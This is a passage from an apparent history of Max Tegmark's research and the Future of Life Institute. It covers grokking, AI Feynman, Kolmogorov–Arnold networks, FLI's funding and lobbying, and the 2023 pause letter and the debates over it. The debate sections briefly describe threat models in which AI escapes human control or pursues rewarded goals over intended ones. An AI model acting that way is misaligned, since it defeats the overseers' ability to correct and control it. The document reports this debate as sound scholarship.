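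Lin and colleagues thought real data often suit deep networks because nature produces them in stages. Their main example came from cosmology, Tegmark's old field. The cosmological parameters determine how matter clumped in the early universe, the clumping shapes the microwave background, and radio noise from the Galaxy and the telescope's electronics then distorts what a satellite records, which for Planck came to about a trillion numbers. They proved that an analyst can work back from the data to the parameters one stage at a time without losing any further information. Each layer of a network could undo one stage.

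The argument explains why a small network could exist better than it explains how training finds one. Lin and his coauthors set learnability aside at the start. They also conceded that simple laws can produce messy data when some of the variables are hidden. No one has written down a low-degree polynomial that describes photographs of cats. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) addresses this gap, accepting that the useful functions are a small fraction of all functions but arguing that the interesting question is how a network that receives pixels finds the ones that recognize dogs.

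The paper also started a dispute with other physicists over renormalization, a method of repeatedly averaging over small-scale detail so that only large-scale behavior remains. In 2014 Pankaj Mehta and David Schwab derived a mapping between one version of renormalization and deep learning, which *Machine Learning for Condensed Matter Physics* (2020) credits with giving theorists a rigorous framework. Lin and his coauthors thought the literature contained "significant misconceptions". They argued that renormalization makes sense only once someone has decided which large-scale quantities matter, so it resembles learning from labeled examples and has little to do with finding patterns unaided. Schwab and Mehta published a comment on the paper within weeks, and *Neural Network Renormalization Group* (2018) cites both.

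The acknowledgments include both of Tegmark's networks of contacts: the Foundational Questions Institute helped pay for the work, and the authors thanked Yoshua Bengio, Bart Selman and Viktoriya Krakovna for discussions. Theorists still use the paper's themes. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis written from a physicist's perspective, names locality and compositionality (building complex things from simpler parts) as two key principles of deep learning, and studies how networks find and exploit them.

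### From data to formulas

If natural laws are simple, a computer can use their simplicity to rediscover them. In symbolic regression, a researcher has a table of numbers and wants the formula that produced it. Kepler solved such a problem by hand when he found, after four years and about 40 failed attempts, that Mars moves in an ellipse. A program can try every formula in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, and the search may take longer than the age of the universe. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) presents a program that shortens the search by first breaking the problem into smaller ones.

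The program begins with units. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, which often means that only certain ratios of the variables matter. It then trains a neural network on the table. The network estimates the unknown function f at points that the table lacks, and the program needs these estimates for two further tests. For symmetry, it adds the same amount a to two variables and checks whether

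f(x₁ + a, x₂ + a) = f(x₁, x₂).

If so, only the difference between the variables matters, and one new variable can replace the two. The program runs similar checks for sums, products and ratios. For separability, it asks whether f is a product g(x₁)h(x₂). In that case, for any fixed values c₁ and c₂,

f(x₁, x₂) f(c₁, c₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂),

and the program can look for g and h separately. It has a similar test for sums. Because the network is only approximate, both tests allow for several times its measured error. Each smaller problem then goes back to the start. Once a piece is simple enough, the program either fits a polynomial of degree four or less or searches through short formulas.

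Newton's law of gravitation illustrates the whole process. The force between two masses depends on nine quantities: the gravitational constant, the two masses and six coordinates. Dimensional analysis reduces these to six dimensionless ratios. The neural network then reveals two symmetries, since only differences between positions matter, and these reduce the six variables to four. It also shows that the dependence on the masses can be separated from the dependence on position. Polynomial fitting solves both parts, the second after the program takes its reciprocal. This took about 100 minutes and a million data points.

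Udrescu and Tegmark tested their program on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. It recovered all of them, while Eureqa, the best software they could find, recovered 71 (68 percent in the paper's conclusion). They had tuned the program on these equations, so they also tried 20 harder ones that they had picked after fixing its settings. It solved 18 and Eureqa solved 3. The gap was much narrower on a third collection, where their program solved 66.7 percent and Eureqa 48.9 percent. Those formulas were mostly arbitrary combinations of elementary functions, without the symmetries and separable parts of real physics. This suggests that the program's advantage came from looking for such structure, as one would expect from the 2016 paper.

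The tests were also easier than working with laboratory data. The standard tables had 100,000 rows of exact numbers, with inputs spread evenly across their range. The program still recovered most of the equations with random noise of one part in ten thousand, but fewer than half with noise of one percent, and it could recover the gravitation example only with noise of one part in 100,000 or less. One of the two failures among the harder equations was a formula for the electric force on a charge near a conducting sphere, which the brute-force search would have needed about a hundred times the age of the universe to find. None of the recovered formulas was new, but Udrescu and Tegmark ended by looking forward to the day when a computer discovers a useful formula that nobody knew.

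Tegmark's interest in the method went beyond physics. In 2018 he gave a talk called "Intelligible Intelligence", and the phrase became his name for his group's whole research program. He describes "replacing black-box neural networks by intelligible intelligence" as the best chance of making human-level AI beneficial, and lists the automatic discovery of formulas and hidden symmetries among the group's results. AI Feynman is a small working example of his plan to extract what a network has learned, since the user keeps a one-line formula and can discard the network. However, a short formula existed in every one of these cases. Nobody knows whether a language model's abilities can be described as briefly, and the group's later attempts to extract whole programs from trained networks also began with simple tasks.

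Udrescu and Tegmark had suggested that a better version of AI Feynman would return a range of formulas, from simple and rough to complicated and exact, and let the user choose. With four colleagues, they built one in *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020), which also looks for more general ways to split a formula into modules. Physicists have since developed many other tools. In 2023, Wassim Tenachi, Rodrigo Ibata and Foivos Diakogiannis published a deep-learning search method that, like AI Feynman, uses units to rule out impossible formulas. *Machine Learning Unveils Finite-volume Energy Shifts in Three-body System* (2026) cites the second version of AI Feynman alongside many newer works, including a 2026 paper that used symbolic regression to rediscover gravity from theories of other forces. AI Feynman was an early entry in a field where most researchers want formulas for physics rather than safer AI.

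### Grokking

In January 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported an effect they named grokking. They trained small networks on tasks such as modular addition, which works like the hours on a clock. With the numbers 0 to 52, for example, 30 + 40 is 17, because the count starts again after 52. The researchers trained a network on some of the sums and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did no better than guessing on the others. If training continued long after that, the network suddenly began to get the unseen sums right too. This is troubling for people worried about AI because it shows that a system can gain an ability abruptly, long after its training score has stopped improving.

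In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) built a model simple enough to analyze. Ziming Liu was then Tegmark's doctoral student. The model represents each number i by an embedding Eᵢ, a list of adjustable coordinates. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs, and a small network, the decoder, turns the total into an answer. Suppose the training examples include 6 + 8 = 14 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same input for both sums and must give the same answer. The four embeddings then form a parallelogram. The model gets more sums outside the training examples right when more of these parallelograms exist.

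Liu and his coauthors then left out the decoder altogether. In physics, an effective theory describes only the quantities that matter at the scale of interest. Here they treated the embeddings as particles that settle into the arrangement with the lowest energy, where the energy is

ℓ = average of |Eᵢ + Eⱼ − Eₘ − Eₙ|² ÷ total of |Eₖ|²,

and the average covers every pair of training sums with the same answer. Each such pair pulls four particles towards a parallelogram. For ordinary addition of the numbers 0 to 9, there are 55 different sums. With fewer than about 40 percent of them in the training set, the pulls usually leave several arrangements possible, and the model cannot work out the rest. With more than that, the only arrangement left is a row of evenly spaced points, which gives every answer correctly. When they trained real networks, the time to reach this arrangement also changed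 sharply at about 40 percent. The theory also gave the right trend for the waiting time, which falls as the training set grows, but not the exact number of steps.

They then varied the speed of learning and the strength of weight decay, a standard technique that steadily shrinks all the weights. They sorted the results into four phases, as one sorts water into ice, liquid and steam:

| Phase | 90% on training examples within 100,000 steps | 90% on unseen examples within 100,000 steps | Gap between the two |
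|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Yes | Yes | Under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | Yes | Yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorization | Yes | No | – |
| Confusion | No | No | – |

Grokking lay between comprehension and memorization, and occurred when the decoder learned quickly enough to memorize the answers before the embeddings became organized. The researchers concluded that it was probably a symptom of badly chosen settings. They tested this on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on addition with 53 numbers. Its embeddings looked random during memorization and formed a circle when it began to generalize. When the researchers also applied dropout, a common remedy for memorization, by randomly switching off many of the decoder's units during training, the network generalized in under 1,000 steps and the delay disappeared.

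Five months later, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, proposed a cause that did not depend on arithmetic. They looked at the weight norm w, the overall size of a network's weights. If one plots the error on training examples against w, the curve looks like an L, because a network with large weights can fit almost any examples. The error on unseen examples looks like a U, with its lowest point at some moderate size w꜀. A network that starts with weights larger than w꜀ quickly finds a solution that fits its training examples but fails elsewhere. After that only weight decay moves it. Weight decay of strength γ shrinks the weights as w(t) ≈ w₀e^(−γt), so the network reaches w꜀ after a time

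t ≈ ln(w₀/w꜀) / γ.

If the weights start at twice the ideal size, the network takes a time of about 0.69/γ to generalize, where γ is the weight decay, so halving the weight decay doubles that time. With no weight decay, the network may never generalize.

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark deliberately produced grokking, in which a network fits its training examples quickly but improves on new ones much later. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with 1,000 examples instead of the usual 60,000, and with enlarged starting weights. They found weaker delays with film reviews and molecules. The network trained on reviews memorized its examples within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000. They could also nearly eliminate grokking in arithmetic by keeping the weights small. They acknowledged that enlarging the starting weights "seems a bit artificial". They argued that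 grokking occurs in arithmetic without this change because a network that has not yet found a good representation of the numbers scores no better than chance on unseen sums, whereas a digit reader with a mediocre representation still does fairly well.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, approached the same puzzle from the opposite direction. Instead of asking when a network generalizes, he and Tom Lieberum took a trained transformer apart to find out how it adds. Nanda and other colleagues published a fuller account in 2023. The network converts each number a into an angle, 2πka/p, for a handful of whole numbers k, where p is the size of the clock. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two angles with the school identity

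cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y,

and picks the answer whose angle matches the total. Going once around the circle changes nothing, so the wrap-around of modular addition comes for free. The circle that Liu's team had seen in the embeddings is a visible part of this mechanism. Nanda's team also found measures that improved smoothly during the long flat stretch, before the network's score on unseen sums jumped. Someone who knew what to measure could therefore have seen the jump coming.

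Nanda's account is stronger as mechanistic interpretability because it identifies the computation. The MIT papers gave at least rough guidance on how much data or weight decay to use, which Nanda's account alone would not. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) surveyed the competing theories and reported that those based on representations or circuits seemed the most popular. It described *Omnigrok*'s mechanism as plausible, but called it "too stringent" to require that all good solutions lie near one weight norm. Vikrant Varma and colleagues combined parts of Nanda's account and the MIT papers. In their explanation, a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one, and weight decay gradually favors the generalizing one because it gets the same results with smaller weights.

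Later experiments contradicted *Omnigrok* in its simple form. Satvik Golechha observed grokking without weight decay, in networks whose weights were growing. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) first let networks train freely on modular addition and found that generalization began at nearly the same weight norm each time. They then rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen level, which Tegmark's group had done only to prevent grokking. The networks generalized at every level within the main range, but the wait grew exponentially, roughly doubling for each 10 percent increase in the norm. Tegmark's group was therefore right that the size of the weights matters, but wrong that generalization requires one particular size. The relationship changed when Truong and colleagues added layer normalization, a rescaling step of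 a kind that most language models include, so the finding may not apply to those models.

This line of research has spread widely and is still active. Truong and his coauthors work at a small research company, a bank and a banking academy in Vietnam, and *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites *Omnigrok* and newer papers that prove when grokking must occur in simplified models. Most theorists now treat the MIT papers as early hypotheses to refine or correct.

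Michaud and Liu then studied why language models improve so predictably as they grow. A model's error falls as a power law, so each doubling in size cuts the reducible part of the error by about the same fraction, yet particular skills seem to appear suddenly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that knowledge comes in separate chunks, or quanta, which a network learns starting with those it needs most often. If the frequency of the kth chunk falls as 1/k^(α+1), the error left after learning n chunks falls as 1/n^α, so many small jumps add up to a smooth curve. They automatically sorted a language model's predictions into such skills and tentatively found that the skills' frequencies roughly matched this distribution. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the distribution from more basic assumptions, but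 suggests that networks learn many chunks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of a network's size well but usually underestimates how fast the error falls with more training.

### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In April 2024 Tegmark's group released the paper that brought its technical work the most attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, proposed a different kind of network. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, each connection has its own adjustable curve in place of a single weight, and the units only add, with no fixed nonlinear function of their own. With inputs xᵢ and one hidden layer, a KAN computes

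f(x) = Σⱼ Φⱼ( Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ) ),

and training shapes every φ and Φ. Each curve is a spline, a smooth line made of short polynomial pieces, whose shape depends on a few coefficients.

The name comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of several variables, over a limited range, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. The theorem does not guarantee that those functions are smooth, and some are too jagged for any practical spline. Many researchers therefore considered it useless for machine learning, though *RPN* (2024) lists several earlier networks based on it. The theorem requires only two layers of curves, but Liu and his coauthors allowed any number, which lets a network build a complicated function from several smooth steps. Like the 2016 paper, this approach relies on the functions of science being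 simpler than functions in general.

Multiplication shows why a KAN might be easier to read. For positive numbers, xy = exp(ln x + ln y). A KAN can represent this with three curves, two logarithms leading into one unit and an exponential leading out. A scientist can plot the curves, recognize them and write down the formula. The four-unit gate computes the same product, but that is hard to tell from its weights. A KAN that trains well on a simple law is thus another method of symbolic regression, one that lets the user replace a curve with the formula it resembles.

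Liu and colleagues claimed that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) beat standard networks in both accuracy and interpretability on small scientific tasks. Smaller KANs matched or outperformed larger standard networks at fitting functions, and the KANs' error fell faster as they grew. The researchers also used KANs to rediscover known laws in one example from mathematics and one from physics. The abstract called KANs "promising alternatives" to the standard design, and much of the public discussion was about whether they would replace it everywhere.

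Other groups soon began testing Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). One had published *A Benchmarking Study of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks on Tabular Data* (2024) by June 2024, and *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Low-Data Regimes* (2024) followed in September. Comparing KANs fairly with standard networks is difficult because a standard connection has one weight, while a cubic spline over five intervals has eight coefficients. Two networks with the same number of connections can therefore differ greatly in their number of parameters and the computation they require. Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang matched both in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024). Standard networks then generally did better at recognizing images, processing text and audio, and ordinary machine learning problems, while KANs did better only at representing formulas. Even on formulas, standard networks matched or beat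 KANs when the researchers gave them splines as their nonlinear function, so the benefit seems to come more from the splines than from their position in the network.

These results weaken the hope of a general replacement but mostly don't affect the narrower claim about scientific formulas. Later in 2024, Liu, Tegmark and colleagues released a revised version, KAN 2.0, intended for scientists. According to *SW-KAN* (2026), they added units that multiply, tools for converting between networks and symbolic formulas, and a way to display a network's structure as a tree. Researchers can use these to look for conservation laws, for example. The multiplying units fix a weakness. A network whose units can only add has to express a general product indirectly, for instance as the difference between two squares, and the reader has to recognize that as a product.

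Engineers and scientists were still adapting the KAN design in 2026. *SW-KAN* replaces the splines with a family of polynomials, and others have used wavelets. *SW-KAN* also describes a KAN by Wang and colleagues that solved equations for the bending and stretching of solids more accurately than comparable standard networks, with less training. *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics* (2026) uses a KAN with just 20 curves to learn the rule for how a system changes over time. *CAT Bond Pricing with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2026) applies the method to catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. *KAN-Dreamer* (2025) tries it inside a world model, the part of an AI agent that predicts the results of its actions. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026)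 calculates the hardware resources needed to run the many variants on a chip.

Other people are building on the group's invention, the KAN, mainly to make better predictions and find readable equations. A KAN with 20 curves is readable because a person can look at all of them, but that advantage fades in a network with billions of connections. To understand the language models that companies were deploying, researchers had to study the standard networks inside them.

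## The 2023 call for a pause and the dispute with AI researchers

While Tegmark and his students were working on small networks, FLI suddenly became rich. It began 2021 with about $2.4 million. That May, Ethereum cofounder Vitalik Buterin gave it a large amount of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that someone had apparently given him days earlier. Bordelon (2024) reported in the Politico article *AI apocalypse* that the gift was worth $665.8 million, a figure from FLI spokesperson Ben Cumming. Musk had donated $10 million in 2015.

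### What FLI did with the money

The price of a coin like this can collapse while its owner is still selling. According to the tax returns on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, FLI took in $670.5 million in 2021, lost $123.6 million on asset sales and finished the year with $537.1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show a further investment loss of $150.8 million in 2022. These losses total about $274 million, or two-fifths of the gift's reported value, which leaves roughly $390 million. Neither source separates the coins from whatever FLI bought with the proceeds, so it is unclear exactly how much the coins sold for.

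Nearly all of that left FLI's books in 2022, as $372.7 million in grants to other charities. Cumming told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the gift had gone to a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants later, and to nonprofits that mainly manage assets, so most of it was not spent in the usual sense. FLI's reported holdings have been small since then, with $5.7 million at the end of 2025, a year in which it spent $46.2 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million, over 99 percent of its income, from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. That money probably came from Buterin's gift, since the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of the gift as an endowment. FLI adds there that Buterin has no role in its decisions and that it takes no money from companies trying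 to build human-level AI.

In July 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant program. It also created fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in "AI existential safety", meaning research on how to keep AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The 2023 fellows were Yawen Duan, Caspar Oesterheld, Kayo Yin and Peter Park. FLI promised them tuition, a stipend and a research fund.

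The grants to organizations were much larger than most of the 2015 grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) lists $1,858,000 for FAR AI, which takes on safety projects too big for a university group and unprofitable for a company. The Alignment Research Center received $1,401,000 for a team that tested whether language models had dangerous abilities; the team later became METR, an independent evaluator. Another $481,000 supported work with Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. By early 2024, according to Bordelon, four groups funded by FLI were advising the American government's new AI Safety Institute. Many of the recipients, however, already focused on AI risk before FLI funded them, so the grants show that existing safety groups grew more than they show that FLI persuaded others to join them.

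In January 2023 *Expo*, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. According to *Expo*, Tegmark had signed a letter of intent, and his brother had written for the paper. The grant did not go ahead. Tegmark said that FLI learned of the paper's positions only through background checks, a few months after making the offer, and then revoked it immediately, long before journalists became involved. FLI stated that it found antisemitism, white supremacy and racism despicable and would never knowingly support a group that espoused them.

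### General-purpose models and the EU AI Act

FLI could now also afford to lobby, and it focused mainly on the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by intended use, with strict rules for uses such as hiring and policing. A language model has no single intended use, so its developer could avoid most of the rules, which would fall instead on any firm that built the model into a product such as a hiring tool. FLI wanted the law to cover the underlying models, which lawmakers called general-purpose AI or foundation models.

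The idea nearly failed in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed regulating foundation models and the talks stalled. FLI published a table comparing the competing proposals, and Jaan Tallinn and FLI's Risto Uuk argued in an opinion piece that leaving out foundation models would hurt startups by making them responsible for systems they had not built. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December that kept the rules. The law as adopted in 2024 required developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models had further duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. The law presumed that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belonged in that group.

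FLI was plainly an active participant in the effort to have the Act cover foundation models, but nobody has shown that the Act would have come out differently without it. Bordelon wrote that FLI's lobbyists "helped ensure" that coverage, and Tegmark and Aguirre, introducing the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026), called the law a milestone "that we helped shape". FLI's newsletter at the time, Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping Up Our Biggest Year Yet* (2023), credited the rescue to pushback from AI experts, academics, civil society organizations "and many others". The policy brief in AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act* had more than 50 signatories, and Timnit Gebru, one of the pause letter's fiercest critics, helped lead it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had also made it awkward to pass an AI law that ignored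 chatbots.

FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress about AI safety in 2023. That autumn, Tallinn said that safety research was "not going to be there in time" and that he would now put his effort into regulation. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, told Bordelon she worried about FLI's influence on lawmakers who did not understand the technology well. FLI favored licences for AI development and limits on freely downloadable models, both of which could protect the leading companies from smaller rivals. Cumming answered that Meta, IBM and others were spending far more to prevent strict rules. That is a fair point about money, but a rule can favor large companies even if its backers don't intend it to.

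### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) responded with a letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which was dated 22 March and became news about a week later. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange a pause quickly.

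The signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors to check that developers followed them. A system that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing hardware, watermarks on synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. They stressed that other AI research could continue. They quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point developers might need independent review before training new systems, and replied that this point had come.

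FLI collected signatures through a form on its website, and its checks were too weak at first. False entries appeared under several names, including Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun. LeCun said he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. FLI then stopped displaying new names until its staff caught up on vetting, and said it had directly verified the prominent signatories at the top of the list. It later reported more than 33,000 signatures, and *High Anx-AI-ety*, a look back at 2023 from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, gave nearly 34,000. The letter's page now shows 31,810. FLI invites people to report signatures added in error, so later removals may explain the drop.

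The signatories' identities matter more than their number. Yoshua Bengio was the most important machine learning researcher to sign, and his institute, Mila, publicized his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems* (2023). At a press conference he explicitly endorsed the six-month pause. Stuart Russell and Bart Selman signed, as did John Hopfield, a physicist who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Zachary Kenton, Viktoriya Krakovna and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind also signed. Krakovna had cofounded FLI, and Kumar had held one of the 2015 grants.

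LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had all been among the first to sign FLI's 2015 letter, which asked for more research, but only Bengio signed the 2023 call to pause training. Even researchers who were worried about AI disagreed about the pause. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about the dangers of AI, but said he had not signed because Chinese developers would carry on if Americans stopped. The heads of OpenAI and DeepMind did not sign either.

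Not everyone who signed the letter wanted the pause it asked for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit, and was mainly concerned about propaganda. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed but doubted that a six-month pause was the best idea. Musk signed the letter and predicted that the leading developers would ignore it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, asked early signatories for their reasons and found that many did not expect a pause to happen, and that relatively few were mainly worried about a looming threat to humanity's survival. Signing the letter is therefore poor evidence that a researcher shared Tegmark's view of superintelligence or even wanted a pause.

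### The objections

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher who had led AI work at Google and Baidu, called the moratorium a terrible idea. He argued that better models would help people in education and health care, and that only government intervention could realistically stop every team from building them. He thought such intervention would be worse, because officials would be halting a technology they did not understand. LeCun, who joined him in an online discussion in April, was willing to regulate products but not research. He thought it premature to design safety measures for human-level AI before anyone had a plausible blueprint for it, much as nobody can fit seat belts to a car that does not exist. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years.

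FLI had partly anticipated Ng's objection. The letter had already asked governments to act if the companies failed to agree, and it cited human cloning as a technology that society had restrained. In April FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause*, which recommended regulating access to computing power, among other measures. Training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialized chips and more money than most organizations had, so a government would need to watch only a few developers. Ng and FLI agreed that a binding pause would need governments, but they disagreed about whether governments should have the power to impose one.

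Aaronson's question was harder to answer, because FLI did not explain why six months would be enough to write protocols for systems that, by its own account, nobody understood. The letter also did not define what made a system "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or how much computation its training had used, so an outsider could not have told whether a company was keeping to the pause.

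Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected for a different reason. (Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team with Gebru, is a different person from Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute.) *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, is the first reference listed in the letter. In a joint statement, they argued that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, flooding the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted developers to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products did. Margaret Mitchell said that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

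Shiri Dori-Hacohen, another researcher whose work FLI had cited, agreed with parts of the letter but disliked how it used her paper. She had argued that existing AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously, and that citing a paper implied only that its authors supported the sentence citing it.

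The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and its demands for liability and watermarking would have applied to existing systems. In October 2023 FLI joined Encode Justice, a youth organization, in another letter on present harms and future threats, and it later campaigned against deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of real people). Gebru's work on the EU brief also shows that the two sides could want the same law. They disagreed about whose account of the danger should guide policy. Limiting the training of larger models makes sense if the main danger is a future machine that escapes control. But a pause in training is not enough if the main danger is how companies behave, because it doesn't affect products already on sale.

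Bender and her coauthors also accused FLI of hype. They thought that the phrase "ever more powerful digital minds" advertised the products FLI claimed to fear. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also argued that FLI exaggerated what language models could do. The critics had some grounds for suspicion, because FLI's evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" included OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and a paper by Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. But later models went far beyond GPT-4, and this objection has held up less well than the others.

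Some critics suspected that Musk wanted to hold back competitors while he prepared his own AI company, which he announced that July. Tegmark found the idea funny and said that Musk had played no part in writing the letter. News reports described FLI as mainly funded by Musk's foundation, although Buterin's little-known gift was more than sixty times the size of Musk's 2015 donation.

Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because the letter asked for too little. In *Time*, he argued that the most likely result of building a superhuman AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and for limits on computing power, which governments would enforce by bombing unauthorized data centres if necessary. If he was right about the danger, a six-month pause was useless. Tegmark had a more practical aim. In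 an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman that April, he described the companies as trapped in a race that none could leave alone, because a chief executive who stopped would fall behind and might lose the job. Public pressure on all the companies at once might let them stop together. The case for a short pause therefore depended on two guesses, that it would be easier to win than a ban and that it would lead to something longer.

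### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio debated LeCun and Melanie Mitchell in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian public debate series. Bengio argued that machines could surpass people within years or decades and that nobody knew how to guarantee what they would try to do. Tegmark warned that people would use powerful AI to cause mass harm and that machines would escape human control, and he pressed his opponents to explain how they would prevent either.

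LeCun answered that engineers would soon abandon current language models, which could not plan and captured little about the physical world. He expected their successors to pursue objectives set by people, within built-in limits, and engineers to make them safe through gradual improvement, as they had with jet engines. Mitchell thought the disaster scenarios were based on speculation. She found it incoherent to imagine a machine clever enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by their instructions.

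Tegmark's *Life 3.0* contains a reply to Mitchell because it treats learning people's goals and adopting them as separate problems. A machine might learn what its designers wanted and still pursue whatever its training had rewarded. LeCun's argument depends on engineers being able to specify safe objectives and notice mistakes while they can still correct them, which Bengio and Tegmark doubted.

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience supported the motion and 33 percent opposed it. Afterwards the split was 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won because the organizers award victory to the side that gains votes, but most of the audience still agreed with Tegmark and Bengio. The audience had bought tickets to a debate, so the result doesn't show what machine learning researchers thought. The line-up is more informative because Bengio and LeCun, who had both won the Turing Award for work on neural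 networks, were on opposite sides. In 2015, critics could still treat fear of AI as a hobby of physicists and philosophers.

### What came of it

No pause took place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. OpenAI's competitors kept building larger models. Tegmark told *The Guardian* that September that he had not expected the companies to stop. He considered the letter a success because it let people voice fears they had kept quiet to avoid sounding like scaremongers.

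FLI claimed more for the letter. In its 2023 report, Tegmark and Aguirre wrote that the letter had "catalyzed a global conversation", then mentioned stronger EU rules, hearings in Congress and the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November. Tegmark was one of about a hundred people at the summit, where 28 countries acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. FLI had recommended a new summit every six months. The next, in Seoul, came six months later, and the Paris summit followed nine months after that.

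The letter drew attention. FLI's newsletter had more than 25,000 subscribers when *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023) announced the letter, and more than 41,000 by December. It is much harder to show that the letter changed policy or researchers' minds, because ChatGPT was four months old, GPT-4 had just come out, and either could have led to the hearings and the summit. Bengio and Hinton both attributed their alarm largely to how capable the new models had become. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that also received a small grant from FLI, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. The pause letter may have made the statement easier to sign, but the statement did not call for a halt and, like FLI's 2015 letter, committed nobody to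 a particular policy.

In a large survey by AI Impacts in late 2023, machine learning researchers broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority, but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The next year, FLI supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to have safety plans. Hinton and Bengio also supported the bill, while LeCun and Ng opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

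## Looking inside language models, 2023 to 2026

From 2023 Tegmark worked with a changing group of younger researchers on standard language models, mainly ones whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2. For each token (a word or fragment of a word), such a model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and every layer of the network adds to these numbers. In the largest Llama 2 model the list has 8,192 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents, often corresponds to a direction in this space. The stronger the feature, the further the point lies in that direction.

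### A map in the activations

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, which had learned only from text. They collected the names of places and events, ran each name through the model and saved the activations on its last token. They then trained linear probes, which predict a quantity such as latitude as a weighted sum of the activations. If A holds the activations for all the training names and Y holds the true coordinates, training finds the weights W that minimize

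‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

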